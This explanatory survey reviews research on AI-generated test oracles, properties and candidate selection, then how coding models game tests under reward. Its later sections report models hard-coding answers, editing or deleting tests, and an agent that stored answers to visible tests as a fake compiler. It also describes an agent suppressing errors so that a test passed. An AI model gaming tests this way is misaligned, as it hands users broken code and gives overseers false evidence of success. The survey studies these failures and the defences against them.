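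The other three sources are an earlier version of the program, criteria a person supplies for the occasion, and obvious signs of trouble such as a crash.

The assertion looks the same whatever its source, so a reviewer can't tell from the test code how much to trust it. Just over half of the studies describe oracles that use no specification. These oracles work on undocumented code, but they offer little to support their verdict if a programmer disputes it. Mughal and Bilal rank the sources by conceptual argument, and they point out that a well-tested second program can be a better guide than a faulty specification.

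### Tests that approve the fault

Zhao and colleagues found that a model given faulty code can write a test that requires the wrong answer. For the faulty route program, such a test would require an answer of 6 for the journey from A to D.

Older test generators have this weakness by design, because they record what a program does and require it to keep doing so. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, examined whether language models do better. They showed four models a test, an assertion and a piece of Java code, sometimes with a small planted fault, and asked whether the assertion was correct. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when the code was right and 47% when it was faulty. The other three models' rates fell by 7 to 16 percentage points.

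Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the models tend to follow what the code does instead of what it should do. But all four models also rejected more of the wrong assertions when the code was faulty, so part of the drop may come from the models answering "incorrect" more often when the code looks odd.

Another of their experiments suggests that models infer a program's purpose partly from names. The researchers took tests written by human developers and replaced the names in them with meaningless ones, so that `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, which describes what the code should do, became `test0`, and `path` became `var0`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%.

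In a follow-up, *On the Risk of Coding Before Testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) warn that when a model writes the code first and the tests afterwards, the tests can repeat the interpretation behind the code and give a false sense of correctness. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) found that generating tests from faulty code reduced the tests' fault detection rate from 25% to about 14%.

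Charoosaei and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, follows such tests through later changes to the code. They planted small faults in 145 past pull requests to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write a test that exposed it when shown the correct and faulty code together. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty version, without seeing the correct one. Depending on the project:

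- 8–17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, so they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code.
- 2.4–4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault.
- 41–70% passed on both versions.
- 16–37% failed on both versions.

In one SciPy pull request, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting. This made a call with default settings raise an error, and the model wrote a test that passes only if the call raises that error.

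A model had already exposed every one of these faults when it could see the correct code, so the low detection rate can't be explained by an inability to write suitable tests. The comparison is a little unfair, because in that earlier step the model had up to eight attempts and could see exactly what had changed. Still, the second time it mainly lacked knowledge of the right behaviour.

The usual way of generating tests makes this worse. A typical tool keeps a test only if it passes on the current code, and revises or discards the others. But a test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. Of the tests a typical tool would have kept, 11–29% required the faulty behaviour.

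These tests also tend to last. At the end of the period studied, 83–91% of them still required the faulty behaviour, and nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the code in question. The developers' own tests eventually failed on 36% of the faults in SciPy, but on only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

The study used artificial faults and one small model, so the percentages may differ for real faults or stronger models. A stronger model may write more tests that expose faults, but a tool that discards every failing test would discard those too.

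Models do much better when a person has already chosen an input that reveals the bug. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) took 36 real Java bugs, each with a developer's test that exposes it, and removed the assertions from the tests. GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, a model for writing code, wrote new ones after seeing only the faulty code. When the prompt included the whole class (the larger unit of code containing the bug), 71% of attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty version, as it should. In 54% of attempts, the test also passed on the corrected version. About a quarter of the tests that seemed to catch the bug therefore also failed on the corrected version.

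This seems to contradict the other studies, since the models saw faulty code here too. The developers' tests probably explain the difference. One test copies a list of permitted web-page elements, adds an item to the original and looks for that item in the copy. A reader can guess from those steps that the copy should not have changed, whatever the code does.

### Conditions from a written description

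A model that sees only a description of the task can't copy a fault from the code, but it can still get the answer wrong. Liang and colleagues gave two small models the text of programming-contest problems and had them write test inputs with expected outputs. In the main set of problems, on inputs where three accepted programs agreed, the models' expected outputs matched the programs' answer only 28% and 50% of the time.

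It is often easier to state a postcondition, a condition on a function's input and output that must hold after every successful run. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, call this task nl2postcond. They measure a postcondition P in two ways, using a correct program r, a set of test inputs T and a collection of faulty programs M:

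- P is correct if P(i, r(i)) is true for every input i in T.
- The power of a correct P to reject wrong programs is the share of programs m in M for which P(i, m(i)) is false on at least one input i in T.

An incorrect postcondition raises false alarms, and a weak one misses faults. Endres and colleagues obtained realistic faulty programs by having models write many solutions to each task and keeping those that behaved differently from the correct program and from one another.

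One of their tasks is to remove every number that occurs more than once in a list, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The written description is unclear about whether one copy of a repeated number should stay. GPT-4 wrote the second and third conditions in the table below, and the first is a weaker one for comparison. The columns show the results for a correct program and three faulty ones given this list.

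| Condition | Correct program: [1, 3, 4] | Keeps one copy: [1, 2, 3, 4] | Changes nothing: [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Returns an empty list: [ ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: the output is no longer than the input | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Wrong: the input and output contain equally many different numbers | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Useful: every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input | pass | fail | fail | pass |

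The weak condition is correct but rejects none of the faulty programs. The wrong condition rejects the correct program, because the input contains four different numbers and the output contains only three. It also accepts the program whose author misread the task.

The useful condition rejects two of the three faulty programs. It accepts the empty list because an empty list contains no number that could break the rule. The tester can catch this fault by also requiring every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the output. A program that returned the right numbers in the wrong order would pass both conditions, so the tester needs a third condition if the order matters.

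GPT-4 produced a correct postcondition for up to 96% of the tasks, depending on the prompt. Its correct postconditions rejected up to 81% of the faulty programs on average. The tasks were short and most had clearer descriptions than this one, so the figures are probably close to the best GPT-4 could do.

The method also caught 64 past bugs in large Java projects. According to its comment, one function returned "a new line with reversed direction", but it kept only about ten digits of precision. GPT-4 wrote a condition requiring the new direction to be exactly the opposite of the old one, which exposed the bug even though the comment does not mention precision.

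The models tended to write complicated conditions when the prompt asked them to cover the whole task. For a function that replaces spaces in a text with other characters, GPT-4 got the full condition wrong. When asked for only one aspect, it wrote that the output must contain no spaces, which is correct but weaker. It is therefore safer to ask for several simple conditions than for one complete condition, and a reviewer can discard a wrong one without losing the others.

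### Property-based tests for whole packages

Early results with property-based tests were poor. In 2023, Vikram and colleagues had models turn the documentation of 40 Python functions into tests that use the Hypothesis library. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* that only 41% of the tests from the best model and prompt ran without an error and passed. The tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

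Those models had one attempt at each test. At Anthropic, Maaz and colleagues built an agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.1, that could run and revise its tests. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, looks at how other code uses it, and proposes properties. Its instructions allow only properties stated explicitly in the code. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is at fault, and it also reviews the tests that pass. The researchers' article *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. After the agent noticed this and removed the wrapping, the test exposed a bug.

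The agent examined 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports, at a cost of $5,474. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn at random after an automatic score removed the worst fifth. They judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. Because of the filtering, the share of valid reports among all 984 may be lower. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which shows how hard it is to judge a bug in someone else's code.

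An automatic ranking helped, as 18 of the 21 reports with the highest possible score were valid. Maaz and colleagues estimate that each valid bug cost about $10, excluding human review. In a later phase, expert reviewers spent an average of an hour on each of the most serious reports, so checking a report cost far more than producing it.

The researchers sent five reports to maintainers, and three led to accepted corrections. One correction was to NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Random numbers from the Wald distribution can't be negative, and the agent used this property to find that NumPy sometimes returned negative ones. The agent's proposed fix was incorrect, so the researchers wrote their own.

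In another package, the agent tested a function that computes a hash, a short code that stands for a piece of data. Its test required different inputs to have different hashes. This property doesn't always hold, because two different inputs can share a hash by chance, but the test exposed a real bug that gave every list the same hash.

General knowledge led the agent to write a wrong property for a function that calculates the date of Easter. Easter falls on a Sunday, so the agent required the function to return a Sunday, but for some years under the older Julian calendar the date it returned was not one. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function's result and the test used different calendars.

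Anthropic's study shows that such an agent can find real bugs in mature software, but not how many bugs the agent missed, because nobody knows how many the packages contain.

*Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a newer tool from Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. The tool is an open-source property-based testing library for coding agents, and Datadog reports that it found 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems. This is the company's own count, but the 500 or more reports that Keles filed, nearly all undisputed, came from his work on this tool.

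That record doesn't mean Ephyra's false alarm rate is far below the 44% in Anthropic's sample. Keles checked as many findings as he could before reporting them, while Anthropic's reviewers judged reports that no person had filtered. A fair comparison would also need the number of findings Keles discarded.

Newer models appear to be better at testing. In danluu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked to fuzz, generated many random inputs that ran mostly the same code. GPT-6 Astra chose inputs that reached different parts of the program and found non-obvious bugs. Elaborate procedures may also be unnecessary. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find violations of a program's unwritten rules, and the simplest methods worked best.

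### Metamorphic relations

A model can also propose metamorphic relations. For the leap-year function, Mughal and Bilal mention that running it twice on the same year should give the same result. Almost every faulty version would satisfy this relation too.

A model might also suggest a plausible but false relation, such as that adding four years never changes whether a year is a leap year. 1896 was a leap year and 1900 was not, so a correct function would fail the test, while a faulty one that only checks whether the year divides by 4 would pass.

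A better relation is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The faulty function would give 100. A function that placed every leap year one year too early would still pass, so the tester should also check a known leap year, such as 2024.

Endres and colleagues' two measures could be used to screen such proposals. A computer can run each relation on a correct function to find the false ones, then on several faulty functions to find those that catch nothing. But someone evaluating new code has no correct function. If they keep only the relations that the program under test satisfies, then with the faulty leap-year function they will keep the false four-year relation and discard the useful one about 97 leap years. Test generators make the same mistake when they discard failing tests.

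Someone who knows the specification therefore has to check each relation, as the trainers did in the student experiment. People can at least inspect a relation that a model has written down, which they can't do if the model simply declares an output wrong. Mughal and Bilal count such a written description as a specification even if the model invented it.

It is much less clear how many of the relations that models propose are valid, and how many are new. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers most often judge AI-written oracles by their resemblance to a known one, and less often by the planted faults they catch. Scoring by resemblance doesn't help here, because it favors a model that repeats a textbook relation, such as sin x = sin(180° − x), over one that finds a useful relation nobody has written down.

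### False alarms and misses

The studies of AI-written checks show which conditions make the checks easier to write, but their figures can't be ranked because the studies measure errors in different ways.

| What the model wrote | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions for developers' tests that trigger a real bug | 24% of the tests that failed on the faulty code also failed on the corrected code | 5% of attempts passed on the faulty code (another 24% did not compile) |
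| Whole tests, from faulty code | 28–54% of tests failed on the correct code | 58–81% of tests passed on the faulty code |
| Postconditions, from a description | No correct postcondition for 4% of tasks, with the best prompt | Correct postconditions accepted 19% of faulty programs on average, at best |
| Property-based tests for published packages | 44% of reviewed reports were invalid | Unknown |

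The first two rows differ most in their misses, although the models were given faulty code in both. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it, which helps to explain the difference. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if the oracle also reports the difference. In the first row, a developer had already found an input that triggers the bug. In the second, the model had to find both the input and the right answer, and the tool pushed it to revise tests that failed.

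These results suggest that it is better to have a model write properties from the requirements before it sees any code, and to ask it to cite the sentence that supports each one. If a test fails, the evaluator can treat the failure as a possible bug instead of having the model revise the test until it passes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis suggest further research on similar precautions, including using a separate model for the tests.

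Separate models can misread a requirement in the same way, so it may also help to ask a model for every plausible reading of an ambiguous requirement, with an example input that gives a different result under each reading. If the requirement is to remove duplicates from a list, the person who wanted the function can say whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4] or [1, 2, 3, 4] without reading any code.

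## Do these methods make AI-written code more correct?

A team can use checks to improve AI-written code in three ways. It can have a model write several programs for one task and choose the one that does best on the checks. It can give the check results to an agent that is still writing the code. If the agent is rewriting an existing program, the team can also compare the new version with the old one.

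### Choosing among candidates

A model that tries a task many times often gets it right at least once, but someone has to find the right program. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, an early model for writing code, solved 47.0% of the HumanEval tasks with one attempt each. With 100 attempts, it wrote at least one correct program for 92.1% of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, tried to pick out the correct programs without any trusted tests:

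1. The model writes 100 programs for the task.
2. The same model writes tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. A computer runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The method returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose a model writes ten route programs and eight tests. Six programs find the shortest route, and four find the route with the fewest roads. Both groups pass five tests. Of the other three, two expect the length of the shortest route and one expects the length of the fewest-roads route. The correct group scores 6 programs × 7 tests = 42 and the faulty group scores 4 × 6 = 24, so the method returns a correct program. But if the model usually treats "shortest" as "fewest roads", six of the programs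 and two of the tests may contain that mistake. The faulty group then scores 42 and the correct group 24, so the method returns a faulty program.

CodeT raised code-davinci-002's score from 47.0% to 65.8%. Choosing from the largest group of programs with the same outputs, without using the model's expected outputs, gave 55.1%, so the expected outputs were useful even though nobody had checked them. A weaker model, InCoder, improved only from 16.4% to 20.6%.

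In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, Wang and Zhu (2024) had GPT-4 reword each task description and write a program from every version, then ran the programs on 20 inputs from a fuzzer. They flagged the original program as suspicious if more than half of the others gave a different output from it on at least one input. The metamorphic relation is that the model should write programs that behave the same when given descriptions with the same meaning.

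With five prompts per task, this method caught 18 of GPT-4's 24 wrong programs and wrongly flagged 12 of the 140 correct ones. Discarding the flagged programs would raise the share of correct programs from 85% of all 164 to about 96% of the remaining 134.

Recent work is often called test-time scaling, which means spending more computing time on each answer instead of on training. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He and colleagues present DiffCodeGen, which has a model write 18 programs and then almost never uses the model again. A coverage-guided fuzzer runs one of the programs for a minute to collect inputs, and DiffCodeGen runs all 18 on them. It measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their results differ, and uses these distances to split the programs into two groups. From the larger group, it returns the program with the smallest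 total distance to the others.

On programming-contest problems, DiffCodeGen raised scores by between 0.5 and 13.5 percentage points. GPT-4o mini improved from 40.9% to 54.4%, while the stronger GPT-5 nano improved from 88.5% to 91.2%. With GPT-4o mini, DiffCodeGen completed the whole benchmark in 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for a method that had the model write the test inputs.

The choice of inputs can matter more than the voting rule. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) had a model list ten kinds of input for each task, such as "an empty list", and write five examples of each. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the programs, choosing one from the largest group that behaved identically on these inputs gave a correct program for 97.2% of tasks. Random inputs gave 89.4%, and the examples in the task description gave 86.6%. Three voting rules gave nearly the same results. He et al.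 argue that model-written inputs can miss subtle differences between programs. The random inputs in this comparison were not guided by coverage, so we can't tell from it whether coverage-guided inputs would do better than model-written ones.

Jiang and colleagues report that their methods beat majority voting by 18 points or more, but their version of majority voting discards any program that raises an error on any generated input, even an invalid one. Taking the first program with no syntax errors is a more useful baseline. On one of their two benchmarks, this baseline did at least as well as their own method in seven of nine set-ups. The models already solved over 90% of those tasks with one program, so voting could not improve the results much.

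### When the most common answer is wrong

The argument for choosing the largest group of programs with matching outputs is that correct programs all give the same outputs, while wrong ones usually differ from one another. *CoSPlay* (2026) adds that each extra random input makes it harder for a wrong program to match any particular set of wrong outputs. This is reasonable for accidental slips, but programs that share a misreading, such as taking "shortest" to mean "fewest roads", will agree on every map the tester tries.

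Models often make the same mistakes. The programmer Dan Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write Clojure programs to read the Zstd compression format. At the lower of two effort levels, 36 of 40 programs failed hidden tests because they used a conversion that raises an error for any byte from 128 to 255. A tester could detect that error by watching for crashes, but a simple vote among the programs would have favoured the faulty ones.

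Jiang and colleagues counted 119 cases in which at least one candidate was correct but the method chose a wrong one. These cases involved only 52 tasks, and the method chose wrongly on 34 of those tasks in more than one set-up, so the errors were not just due to chance. In 88 of the 119 cases, the single program that the model wrote by always choosing its most likely next word was correct, so generating more programs and voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

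He and colleagues acknowledge that DiffCodeGen can confidently choose a wrong program when most candidates share a misconception or when the task is ambiguous. They say the majority assumption holds for the vast majority of programming tasks, but their own figures don't support such a strong claim. In one experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, the larger group contained at least 60% of the candidates for 489 of 511 tasks, yet the chosen program was correct for only 54.4% of all tasks. It was therefore wrong on more than 200 of those 489. Some of these majorities reflect less agreement than their size suggests, because the method always makes two groups and the larger one can contain programs that behave differently.

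One precaution is to return nothing when agreement is weak. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a method that returns a program only if the largest group of agreeing candidates makes up a chosen share of the total. This can filter out tasks on which the model is guessing, but the method will still return a wrong program if nearly every candidate reflects the same misunderstanding.

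Another option is to have a language model judge the disagreements between candidate programs instead of counting votes. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) does this by comparing candidates in pairs, so a correct program can win even when most candidates are wrong. The method provably returns a correct program if the model's judgments are accurate, but a model that misinterpreted the task may also misjudge the outputs.

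### Feeding counterexamples back to the model

Choosing among candidate programs can't help if all of them are wrong, so other methods use failed checks to repair a program. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes ordinary tests, then the program, and may change either after each run. This lets it correct a wrong test, but it can also change a correct test to match a faulty program.

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a model write properties instead of expected outputs. For each task, the model proposes five properties and turns them into code. The system discards any property that conflicts with the examples in the task description, then runs the program on 64 inputs that the model wrote. If the program violates a property on several inputs, the system returns the shortest input to the model, along with the program's output and the violated property. The model then revises the program,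 and the process can repeat up to five times.

To see whether the properties themselves helped, the researchers described the same failure to the models in two ways. The models solved 28.1% of hard contest problems before any feedback. Giving them the input, the wrong output and the expected output raised this to 32.0%, and describing the failure as a broken property raised it to 36.2%. On easy problems, giving the models the shortest failing input raised scores by 13.2 points, compared with 9.1 for the longest.

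With the complete method, DeepSeek-R1-32B's score on a set of contest problems rose from 64.4% to 76.5%, compared with 73.6% for the best of the other repair methods. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 63.1% to 75.5%. However, about half of the wrong answers still passed every property. Before any repair, adding the properties to the programs reduced the share of silent wrong answers from 25.3% to 12.6%.

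The paper describes this as a way out of the "cycle of self-deception", in which a model's tests repeat the mistakes in its code. Its main evidence is that the model judged solutions correctly for 87% of 100 problems but solved only 63%. Checking was easier than solving, but a model can still base a property on the same misreading as its program. Using another model to write the properties didn't improve the results, although the other models were no stronger. The method also needs correct examples to filter out bad properties, and a user with a new task may not have any.

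### Telling an agent how to test

Most developers try to apply these methods by telling a coding agent to "use property-based testing" rather than by building a special system. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu tested such instructions on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to implement Zstd in Rust from its written specification. Luu compared 26 prompt conditions, including one with no extra instruction and others that named a technique, a library or a proof tool. He ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and measured how often the program passed every held-out test.

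On average, this happened in about 63% of runs at the lower level and 77% at the higher one. No technique did much better than the rest, and giving no extra instruction did better than most. "Make no mistakes", which Luu had included as a joke, scored slightly higher than no extra instruction. He attributes this to chance, so other small differences between conditions may also be due to chance.

The agents' work explains why the instructions helped so little. Luu found that agents mostly wrote their usual tests and added a superficial version of the technique:

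- For differential testing, no agent wrote two complete implementations. When agents did write part of the program twice, they tended to repeat the same bug.
- With QuickCheck, 63 of 160 runs checked only one property, and many random inputs were so malformed that the program rejected them at once.
- For metamorphic testing, agents chose some valid relations, but not for the parts of Zstd that they often got wrong.
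- For fuzzing, agents generated structured random inputs in only 10 of 160 runs. Those inputs exposed real bugs in about half of the ten.

Even tests of the right feature could be useless. Agents often failed to reverse the order of certain streams of bits, then tested their programs with data that read the same in both directions. The faulty programs passed because the bug didn't affect the test's result, as happens when the tester checks the faulty route program by reversing a journey.

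Luu also wrote short instructions asking agents to list likely mistakes and alternative readings, then find inputs for which the results would differ. Agents given these instructions scored highest, but they rarely followed the advice to work out answers again from scratch. One agent correctly identified the bit order as a risk but chose data that couldn't expose the mistake.

In these results, someone named a technique and left the agent to apply it without further guidance. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that several people who adopted his more closely guided way of testing found bugs that asking an agent to "test more" had missed. This evidence is encouraging but anecdotal, and Luu admits he is biased because he spent ten years at a hardware company that relied on randomized tests.

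Luu later reported on his site, danluu, that he had repeated the experiment with GPT-6 Astra. At the lower effort level, it passed all the held-out Zstd tests in over 99% of runs, for about $1 a run instead of $3.50. Switching to the newer model improved the results far more than any instruction had. The newer model also used the techniques better, but it passed the Zstd tests too often for them to show whether this made the programs more correct.

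Luu therefore tried a harder task, rewriting Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Agents worked for about 14 rounds on average. No condition reached a perfect score, so he measured the share of held-out tests that passed. This time, many techniques did better than no instruction. Libraries for property-based testing led agents to write useful tests, and differential testing made them examine the program's expected behaviour more carefully. Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes small tests before the code, did worse than no instruction, as it had with the older model.

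Luu warns against reading too much into the results. The experiment cost about $90,000 at list prices but had only 25 runs per condition. Every technique was compared with the same 25 runs without instructions, so if those runs did badly by chance, every technique would look better than it is. A small change in a prompt's wording can also change the results, and another task might favour other techniques. He thinks it would take at least 100 times as many runs to answer these questions. Some of the techniques plausibly help current agents, but the experiment can't show which ones.

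### Comparing a rewrite with the original

Pandoc is a convenient task because a working version already exists. Luu took it from ProgramBench, gave the agents some of the tests and held back others. If an agent can also run the original, it can generate new documents, convert them with both programs and investigate every difference, so it isn't limited to inputs that someone else chose.

Claude agents that built a C compiler in 2026 could check it against GCC. Compiling a program with both and comparing the results can reveal a fault, but in a large program it may be hard to find the file that the new compiler got wrong. A tester can then compile most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, changing the split until only one or two suspect files remain, much as testers shorten a failing input.

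The comparison should also cover the whole program, since only a run of the complete model exposed the missing code in the NICAM translation.

Translations from C into Rust are also difficult to check because the original may be wrong on test inputs that its users never try. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that are easy to make in C, and Luu found many such errors when agents wrote Pandoc in C and C++. If a faulty C program reads past the end of an array, it may keep running without any sign of the error, while an ordinary Rust translation stops with an error. Comparing the two programs then shows a difference, even though the fault is in the original.

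A tester therefore can't require identical behaviour on every input. Running the C program with a sanitizer can identify many of the inputs to exclude. If the two programs agree on the remaining inputs, that is good evidence that the translation is faithful, even if nobody can follow the new code. However, a faithful translation also keeps the original's other mistakes.

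## What happens when code is optimised to pass its tests?

Testers developed these methods to find accidental mistakes. A programmer who forgets that an angle can be 180° doesn't know which inputs the tester will try, so the mistake is unrelated to the tests. This changes when a developer trains a model on test results, or tells an agent to keep working until the tests pass. Any program that passes then counts as a success, even if it doesn't do the task.

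Suppose the only test of a route program checks the distance from A to D on the four-road map. A program that ignores the map and always returns 5 will pass. If the tester generates a new map on which the road B–C has length 4, the right answer is 6 and the program fails.

A check that finds an accidental fault can miss a program optimised to pass its tests. Dividing the road from A to C exposed the fewest-roads fault, but it can't expose a program that always returns 5, because the division shouldn't change the answer and this program's answer never changes. Multiplying every length by ten missed the fewest-roads fault, but it exposes this program because the answer should rise to 50.

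Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the steps that led to a reward more likely. Suppose the reward is for passing the tests, and on a hard task the model solves the problem in 1% of its attempts and passes by a shortcut in 3%. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts are shortcuts, so training mostly strengthens the shortcut, even without any intent to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent it. In programming, reward hacking often means gaming the tests, that is, passing them without doing the task.

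### How often models game tests

Gaming is hard to count when the tests can't distinguish it from honest work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) got around this by making honest success impossible. They altered the tests of two existing benchmarks to contradict the written tasks, so any program that passes must violate the specification. For example, a task might ask for the length of the shortest route while a test requires the wrong length. They instructed the models to stop and report such a test instead of fitting the code to it.

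GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems when one expected value was wrong.

Newer models also game tests. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. On impossible coding problems, the model gamed the tests 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.0% of the time, or 37.5% when told not to.

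Agents game tests much less often when the tests are fair. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 contest problems and let them read and edit the tests. On the 145 clear problems, the agents hard-coded answers to particular tests in 0–2.1% of cases. They did so on two to four of the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Claude Code also submitted partial solutions to 20.7% of the clear problems, for example by solving small inputs properly and guessing on large ones. Gabor and colleagues don't count these as reward hacking, but a user would still get a wrong program.

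These results suggest that models game tests mainly when they can't find a legitimate way to pass. Zhong and colleagues found some direct support for this, as letting models retry after a failure raised the average gaming rate from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks.

Training on rewards also seems to increase gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every leading model tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a review of one model's attempts at its training tasks, in which 30% of attempts fitted the code too closely to the visible tests. These attempts passed less often than average (52% against 60%). The model retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those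 passed.

For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used software to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. The company found some cases where the model edited or deleted tests to pass, and some where it aimed at what it guessed the grader wanted, but the card doesn't give the frequency of either.

### The gap between visible and held-out scores

Another way to measure gaming is to compare a program's score on tests its author can see with its score on held-out tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large tasks, from a data format reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined those features. The specification required the combinations to work, so a program that followed it would pass both sets.

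Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

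In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The system that chose among the agent's versions discarded the real compiler because it compared only scores on the visible tests.

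Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not use columns from two joined tables.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent can honestly try to make the features work together and fail, especially in an operating system. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a program that fails hidden tests counts as gaming only if a monitor confirms that the program copied values from the tests or returned fixed answers. The rate is the share of such programs among those that pass the visible tests. If the rate covered all programs, a model too weak to pass any test would appear perfectly honest. But this rate leaves out failed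 attempts at gaming, which Gabor and colleagues also found.

The broader measure may be more useful to someone who uses the program, because a database that can't combine its features is broken whether or not its author took a shortcut.

### What each defence removes

The main defences each remove a different opportunity for gaming:

| Defence | What it removes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
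| Held-out tests | Knowledge of the particular tests | A shortcut that works on most similar inputs |
| Fresh random inputs | A fixed set of inputs to memorise | A fault on inputs the generator never produces |
| Properties | Listed answers to copy | A wrong output that has the property |
| A tester separate from the author | The author's control over what the tests check | A misreading that both share |
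| Tests the author can't edit | The chance to change the tests | Code fitted to the tests |

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the model, gaming fell almost to zero. The design of their experiment made this likely, since gaming meant matching a wrong expected value, which a model can hardly do without seeing it. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, fair tasks. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, three partial solutions passed the held-out tests, which came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. A few honest programs failed a held-out test. Held-out tests also lose some of their value if developers use the results as a training reward, because training then favours whatever passes the tests, even though the model never reads them.

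A program can't store the answers to **fresh random inputs**, such as maps generated after it was written. The tester still needs a way to judge the new outputs, such as a second route program that is slow but simple. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) cites work that exposed models' shortcuts by presenting puzzles again in an equivalent form. This is a metamorphic test, like renaming the towns on a map and checking that the distances stay the same.

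Random inputs still miss faults with very rare triggers, such as one particular road length among billions, so someone who wanted to hide a fault would choose this kind. Rewarding a model for passing tests neither encourages nor discourages such faults, because they don't affect the score. The faults that survive training will therefore tend to be those the tests can't reach.

The more wrong answers a property rules out, the harder it is to game. A program can meet all three conditions for shortest distances only by returning the right distances. The program that always returns 5 fails because the distance from A to itself must be 0. The road property alone would not have caught it, since 5 is never more than 5 plus the length of a road.

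Most properties are closer to the road property. Many wrong programs passed all of PGS's properties even though nobody had trained the model to satisfy them. Training can teach a model to exploit a loose criterion. When the Qwen team used an AI judge that scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. A judge that operated the pages and observed the results did not have this problem.

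**A separate tester.** If the model that writes the code also writes the tests, it can pass by writing easy ones. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes UTRL, a method that trains two models against each other. One is rewarded for writing tests that expose faults, and the other for writing code that passes those tests. A small model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) notes that the test writer also needs a reward for valid tests, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting correct code. The UTRL result is evidence that a separate tester can write good tests, but not that it reduces gaming.

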